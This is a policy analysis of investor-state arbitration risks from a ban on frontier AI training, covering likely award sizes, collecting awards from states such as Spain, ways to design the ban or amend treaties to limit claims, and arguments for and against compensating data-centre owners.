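Suppose Emirati investors had spent €10 billion on a campus when France banned frontier training, and the campus was still worth €6 billion for other uses or resale. They would claim €4 billion. France would pay €1.2 billion at Vattenfall's ratio and €0.8 billion at the pooled ratio. The general record of treaty cases suggests an average payment of about €0.3 billion. If the campus had not yet opened, France would insist on a valuation based on costs, and the investors would have trouble claiming expected profits on top of those costs.

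The upper limit is much higher. If Emirati investors alone had paid for a finished €50 billion campus and France closed it, they could claim up to €50 billion. If France paid the same share of the claim as Vattenfall received, it would owe €15 billion, far more than ConocoPhillips won before interest. This is very unlikely, because it requires the most expensive version of the plan, no French or other investors, no resale value and a severe ban.

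### Collecting an award

States usually pay when they lose, but the most quoted figure probably overstates how reliably they do. ICSID (2024) studied 151 damages awards, issued up to the end of 2021, for which it could find payment information. The losing side had paid voluntarily or settled in 66% of them.

The well-known figure of 90% is the share of 111 awards in which the losing side had paid or settled. In another 7%, the winner had collected by going to court. The figure excludes 40 other awards whose outcome was unknown, including those still before the courts. Awards still in court are mostly ones that a state has refused to pay, so excluding them raises the success rate. ICSID also counted an award as satisfied if the investor had accepted part of the money, so investors may have collected less than 90% of the money awarded.

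*Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford, Peat and colleagues, 2022) notes that most states and investors do not publish direct information about payment. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2023 study of the states that investors sue most often, in which the number of unpaid awards had almost doubled within a year.

Spain is the best-known rich country that does not pay investor-state awards against it. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026) reports that it has between 15 and 24 unpaid awards, worth about $1.5 billion. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) gives a total of more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs. Staunton, in European Business Magazine, breaks down a similar total into €1.754 billion of compensation, €298 million of interest for late payment and €239 million of legal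 costs. The interest and legal costs add about 30% to the compensation.

Much of Spain's resistance to paying comes from the conflict between investment treaties and EU law. A tribunal ordered Spain to pay €101 million to Antin, a group of investors from Luxembourg and the Netherlands, according to a European Commission decision on EUR-Lex. The Commission treated the award as state aid, and Nacimiento and colleagues report that Spain must not pay Antin or any buyer of the award. An Emirati investor with an award against France would not face the intra-EU objection. It still could not be sure of prompt payment, because Spain also resisted paying Eurus, a Japanese company.

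If a state refuses to pay an ICSID award, the investor can ask the courts of any ICSID member to enforce it. ICSID reviewed 124 court decisions and found that an overwhelming majority of courts recognize and enforce its awards. Collecting the money is harder, because the ICSID Convention leaves each country's rules on state immunity in place, and these rules generally let creditors seize only property that the state uses for commercial purposes. A creditor could not normally take an embassy or a warship, but it might take the income of a state-owned business if the court treated that income as the state's own.

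Investors have won several judgments against Spain outside the EU. Nacimiento and colleagues report that an Australian court ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million on four awards. In the United States, a federal judge entered judgment for $28.1 million over wind energy investments, according to Mealey's *Judge Awards $28.1M Against Spain In ICSID Energy Award Case* (2026). These orders confirm that Spain owes the money, but the investors still have to find assets to seize.

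The most promising assets creditors have found so far are in Belgium. The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire* reports that the courts froze payments due to Spain's state-owned air navigation company from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. Staunton writes that creditors have also looked for American companies that owed money to Spanish sports bodies around the football World Cup.

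Searching for a state's property to collect on an award can take years. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman with an award against Russia, spent more than a decade pursuing Russian property in several countries and recovered only part of what he was owed. The Czech Republic, by contrast, paid a $355 million award even though the sum reportedly strained its budget. States have reasons to pay, because an unpaid award accrues interest and can hurt their credit ratings and deter investors. Most governments that host large AI data centers have a lot to lose in each of these ways.

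No investor has ever won a treaty case against the United States, so whether it would pay an award is untested. Sovereign immunity would make most of its property abroad hard to seize. A state that took over a data center under version C and then sold computing to foreign companies would be more exposed, because an unpaid owner could try to intercept the customers' payments, the way Spain's creditors pursued air navigation fees.

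## How could a ban be designed to limit claims?

A government can weaken most claims by writing the ban carefully, above all by allowing inference and by paying the owners it hurts most. To block claims, it needs the investor's home state to agree to withdraw consent to arbitrate over the ban, narrow the old treaty's wording or end the treaty. Governments have used all of these tools in other fields, but how well they would work for a training ban has to be inferred.

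### Choices in the law itself

A domestic law binds the state that passes it and every data center owner there, but foreign owners keep their right to arbitrate. A well-designed law reduces their losses and weakens their legal arguments.

| Choice | What it costs the government | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice and a transition period | The danger lasts longer | Dutch coal ban |
| Same rules for foreign and domestic owners | No exemption for a favored company | California's ban on the fuel additive MTBE |
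| Permission for inference | Inspectors must check what the chips are doing | Dutch coal plants, which may burn other fuels |
| Hardship clause | Officials must judge individual cases | Dutch coal law |
| Fixed compensation | Public money and, in the EU, a state-aid review | Germany's payments for closing lignite plants |

Advance notice is very valuable to owners, but it creates a problem for a government that fears the next model. If parliament announced a ban on frontier training a year before it took effect, laboratories could use that year to start their largest runs. The government could instead stop new runs at once and help owners in another way, for instance by covering a site's power contract while the owner looked for inference customers. The Netherlands made a similar trade with the owner of the Hemweg coal plant.

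A hardship clause would mainly help remote clusters that have lost their only tenant. The law could define in advance which sites qualify, such as those that earned most of their revenue from training and have found no inference customer within a year. Without a definition, officials would have wide discretion, and a foreign owner who was denied relief could allege discrimination.

The state could set compensation by a formula instead of arguing about future profits. For example, it could pay the original price of the chips, minus a quarter of that price for each year of use, minus what the chips are still worth for inference. An owner that paid $3 billion two years before the ban, and whose chips are now worth $1 billion, would receive $500 million. The state could require owners who accept the money to give up all other claims, as Germany did in its nuclear settlement. If an owner took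 the money and could still sue, a tribunal should deduct the payment from any award.

Germany also compensated energy companies for phasing out lignite, a low-grade coal. *Paying polluters* (Boyd, 2023), a report to the UN General Assembly, puts the compensation for RWE and LEAG at more than $4.5 billion and argues that Germany overpaid to head off treaty claims. This argument has some support, because Germany's finance ministry warned the chancellor's office in 2019 that closing coal plants by regulation would raise the risk of litigation under the Energy Charter Treaty. But RWE is a German company and had no treaty claim, so that risk cannot explain the whole sum.

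### Tools that need another government

| Tool | Whom it binds | Main cost | Where governments have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of consent to arbitrate over the ban | States that join, and their investors | Each state's own investors lose the same protection abroad | Tobacco clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership |
| Joint interpretation of an existing treaty | Tribunals under that treaty, if it makes interpretations binding | Slow negotiation | NAFTA in 2001; the EU–Canada agreement in 2026 |
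| Joint termination, including the sunset clause | States that ratify it, and their investors | Investors lose every treaty claim, not just those over AI | 23 EU states in 2020 |
| Claims commission or lump sum | The governments that agree to it, and their nationals | A fund, and sometimes decades of work | Iran–United States Claims Tribunal |

### Withdrawing consent to arbitrate

Governments negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership while Philip Morris's cases against Australia and Uruguay were still running. They added a clause that lets a member refuse arbitration of any claim against a tobacco control measure. The member can refuse in advance or after an investor has filed, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. The CPTPP kept the clause, which applies only if a government chooses to use it. Other member governments can still bring a dispute over the same measure.

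The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, asked why the negotiators singled out tobacco when they could have written a general exception for legitimate regulation, and concluded that the reason was probably political. A clause on AI training would face less of this criticism if it were part of an agreement about AI training.

A ban treaty could include a clause that stops investors from one member from using any existing treaty to arbitrate against another member over a measure that implements the ban. If Britain, Japan and the UAE all joined, an Emirati fund could not use the UAE's BIT with Britain against Britain, and SoftBank could not use the CPTPP. A Singaporean fund could still sue Britain if Singapore stayed out. The clause would also have to take effect before an investor filed at ICSID.

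The drafters would have to decide which measures the carve-out covers. *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher, 2025), a policy brief that calls for abolishing these claims, points out that a carve-out for fossil fuels is easy to define but one for "climate policy" is hard. A training threshold measured in FLOP is fairly easy to define. It is harder to decide whether the carve-out should also cover closing a site, restricting chip exports or seizing chips. If it covered seizure, a government could take $4 billion of hardware and the foreign owner could seek compensation only in the local courts. Home states would probably find it easier to accept a carve-out limited to bans and closures.

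The clause also has to remove the tribunal's power to hear the claim, because declaring that states may adopt the measure is not enough. In Eco Oro v. Colombia, a Canadian mining company challenged Colombia's protection of a high-altitude wetland. As Tienhaara and colleagues explain, the tribunal accepted that the treaty's environmental exception covered the policy but held that this did not free Colombia from having to compensate the company.

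Two governments can limit investor claims more quickly by exchanging letters. New Zealand has used side letters to exclude investor arbitration with some of its CPTPP partners. Britain and Japan could exchange a narrower letter covering only a training ban.

The evidence that investors avoid countries that refuse arbitration is weak, although this is the usual objection to refusing it. Mehranvar cites a 2021 meta-analysis of 74 studies, which found that investment treaties have a negligible effect on foreign investment. A clause limited to AI training should affect investment even less. It might deter someone from building a remote training cluster, but a government planning a ban would presumably welcome that.

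### Agreeing on what the old treaty means

The parties to a treaty can adopt a joint interpretation that narrows the grounds on which investors can win but leaves their right to sue in place. The EU and Canada adopted one for their trade agreement, CETA, on March 5, 2026. According to IISD's *CETA Joint Committee Adopts Binding Interpretation to Protect Climate and Environmental Measures* (2026), it establishes that non-discriminatory climate and environmental measures do not breach the rules on fair treatment or indirect expropriation.

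The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/435* (2024) was more qualified. It kept an exception for measures whose impact is "clearly and obviously excessive" in light of their aim. It also contained several points that a government defending a training ban would want:

- Indirect expropriation requires that the investor be "radically deprived" of its investment, as if its rights had ceased to exist.
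- A promise creates legitimate expectations only if it was specific, unambiguous and suitably formal, for instance a written statement from the competent authority.
- Tribunals must take account of money the investor has already received from a domestic compensation scheme.

Under the first point, the owner of the campus whose value fell from $10 billion to $500 million might lose an expropriation claim that it could win under an older treaty. The draft singles out climate measures, so governments would need to add AI to their own text. They should also start early, since the draft was adopted more than two years after the EU approved it.

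Governments would do better to interpret a treaty before they adopt a ban than after the first claim, because an interpretation issued during a case causes trouble. In the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* (2002), an American lumber company complained about how Canadian officials had audited it. The tribunal found a breach of the fair-treatment rule on April 10, 2001. On July 31, the three NAFTA governments issued the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001), which tied that rule to the customary minimum standard. The arbitrators suspected that the governments had amended the treaty rather than interpreted it, but they applied the new reading and found that Canada had breached even the minimum standard. Later NAFTA tribunals generally accepted the notes.

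### Ending a treaty

A state that unilaterally withdraws from an investment treaty remains bound by its sunset clause. Suppose the United States gave notice in January 2027 under a BIT that follows the American model. The treaty would end in January 2028 but would protect existing investments until January 2038. Chips bought in 2027 would be obsolete long before then, so the treaty would protect them for their entire useful life.

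Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the oil company Rockhopper still filed a claim over an offshore drilling ban the next year. According to Mehranvar, a committee annulled Rockhopper's 2022 award in June 2025 because an arbitrator had not disclosed an old criminal conviction, and Rockhopper filed again that September, nearly ten years after Italy left.

Leaving a treaty at least keeps later investments out of it, as Mehranvar notes. For existing investments, the two governments can avoid the wait by canceling the sunset clause together. EU states did this in the *Agreement for the termination of Bilateral Investment Treaties between the Member States* (2020), which ended one list of treaties along with their sunset clauses and canceled the sunset clauses of a second list of treaties that had already ended. The states signed it in May 2020, but it barred arbitrations begun on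 or after March 6, 2018, the date of the *Achmea* judgment.

In return, investors with older pending cases could ask for settlement talks under an impartial facilitator, or drop the arbitration and go to a national court even if the normal deadline had passed. Governments that canceled treaty claims over a training ban could offer data center owners similar access to their courts.

The agreement needed only two ratifications to enter into force, which it did in August 2020 (Bray and Kapoor, 2020, *Agreement on the Termination of Intra-EU BITs*). But it bound each state only once that state had ratified it, and Portugal, the last of the 23 states, was not bound until October 2022 (Dutch government treaty database, *Agreement for the termination of bilateral investment treaties between the member states*).

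Lawyers disagree about whether states can cancel a sunset clause for investors who have already relied on it. The states wrote the treaty and can normally change it by consent. Investors argue that the clause exists to protect them when governments change their minds. The states' argument is strongest when every party to the treaty agrees to the cancellation, as both parties to a bilateral investment treaty can.

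It is weaker when only some members of a larger treaty agree. The EU states' separate agreement on the Energy Charter Treaty, reproduced in the European Union's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), is worded as a statement of what the treaty has always meant between them. Courts outside the EU have been unreceptive to the argument behind it. In January 2026 the Singapore International Commercial Court, in *DNZ v DOA and another* (2026), refused to set aside an award that an EU state had challenged on this ground. Mondaq reports that a second Singapore ruling soon followed and that both are in line with English, Swiss and Australian decisions. The January judgment came a month before the EU states signed their agreement, so it did not test the agreement itself.

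### Paying through a commission

Governments can also settle the claims together, outside ordinary arbitration. The best-known example is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, which the two countries created in January 1981 as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. American companies had lost factories, contracts and bank deposits in the Iranian revolution, and many had sued Iran in American courts. The United States ended those lawsuits and sent the claims to the tribunal.

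The tribunal has nine members: three chosen by each government and three from other countries. Claimants filed nearly 4,000 claims by the January 1982 deadline. Companies presented their own claims of $250,000 or more, and their governments presented the smaller ones. To guarantee payment, the two governments put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account, which Iran had to refill whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants have received more than $2.5 billion.

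In 1990 Iran paid a lump sum of $105 million to settle all the smaller claims, and an American commission divided the money among the claimants. A lump sum is quick for the state that pays, but investors bear the risk that it won't cover their losses. If Britain paid the UAE $2 billion for losses that a commission later assessed at $5 billion, each Emirati owner would receive 40 cents on the dollar.

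A commission for a training ban could use one valuation formula for every site, which would avoid contradictory awards and overlapping claims by shareholders and lenders. Paying the awards would be harder, because governments that agreed to ban training would have to contribute to a fund before they knew what they owed. When the United States and Iran negotiated their 1981 claims settlement, the United States already held Iranian money. Some investors might also sue their own government for giving up their claims. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the president's power to suspend lawsuits against Iran but left open whether the suspension was a taking of property that required compensation.

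### Do possible claims deter governments?

Governments may delay, weaken or abandon rules because investors might sue, an effect called regulatory chill. If this is common, an investment treaty could affect a training ban even if no investor files a claim.

The best evidence that possible claims influence policy comes from governments' own statements. Denmark chose 2050 as the end date for its oil and gas production, and its climate minister said that an earlier date would have meant "incredibly expensive" compensation. According to Boyd, the 2050 date affected only one license. Tienhaara and colleagues report that New Zealand's former climate minister has acknowledged that the country did not limit oil and gas further partly because of possible claims. New Zealand also delayed plain packaging for cigarettes while it waited for the result of Philip Morris's case against Australia.

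These statements are fairly convincing, though a minister may also blame foreign investors for a decision made for other reasons. Boyd also quotes arbitration lawyers who say that a threat alone can stop a regulation, but their testimony is less useful because making such threats is a service they sell.

Mehranvar cites a 2021 statistical study by Berge and Berger, which found that pending claims are associated with less new environmental regulation in states with capable bureaucracies. This association cannot prove that the claims caused the slowdown. A country might attract claims after passing many new rules, then pass fewer because it already has most of the rules it wanted.

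But governments have often gone ahead despite the risk of claims. Australia and Uruguay kept their tobacco rules, and New Zealand eventually adopted plain packaging. The Netherlands banned coal power, Germany closed its nuclear plants while Vattenfall was suing, and Spain cut its solar payments despite dozens of claims. Switzerland told Boyd that states owe nothing for climate measures that are proportionate and non-discriminatory. Boyd replies that such measures have already led to large claims and payments. Boyd, Mehranvar and Tienhaara all want to end investor-state arbitration, and most of their examples are of governments backing down, which may overstate how often that happens. But the record also understates it, because a rule that officials quietly dropped leaves little trace.

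The examples suggest that claims are more likely to delay or soften a policy than to prevent it. They might lead a government to give a training ban a higher threshold, a later start or an exemption for existing sites. The United States seems less exposed than most countries because the largest foreign investors have no treaty to use against it. A smaller country with one enormous Gulf-owned campus would have more reason to hesitate before adopting a ban.

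### The investors' case for compensation

Investors can argue that a fair ban would include compensation. If a ban makes everyone safer, it seems unfair for a few owners to bear most of the cost, particularly if they built legally and governments competed to host their data centers. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar reason for the takings clause in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), holding that it stops the government from forcing some people alone to carry burdens that the public as a whole should bear. Governments that end investment treaties sometimes accept part of this argument. When Portugal signed the 2020 EU agreement to end such treaties, it declared that the expectations they had created deserved effective legal protection, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

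A reliable offer of payment also gives owners less reason to resist a ban. Owners who expect to lose everything will lobby against it, challenge it in court and perhaps hide chips from inspectors. The state can make the payment depend on cooperation with inspectors.

The main objection to compensation is that it rewards investors for taking a risk they should have foreseen. Boyd objects that paying fossil fuel companies to stop reverses the principle that polluters should pay. Guaranteed compensation could also encourage the construction a government wants to discourage, since investors would keep the profits if training stayed legal and pass the losses to taxpayers if it did not. And treaty compensation goes only to foreign investors, so the Bahraini owner of a campus might be paid while the American owner of an identical one got nothing.

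A domestic scheme could answer the last two objections by paying all owners on the same terms and excluding anything they spent after the government first announced the ban. It would not satisfy people who think frontier training is reckless and that nobody should be paid to give it up.
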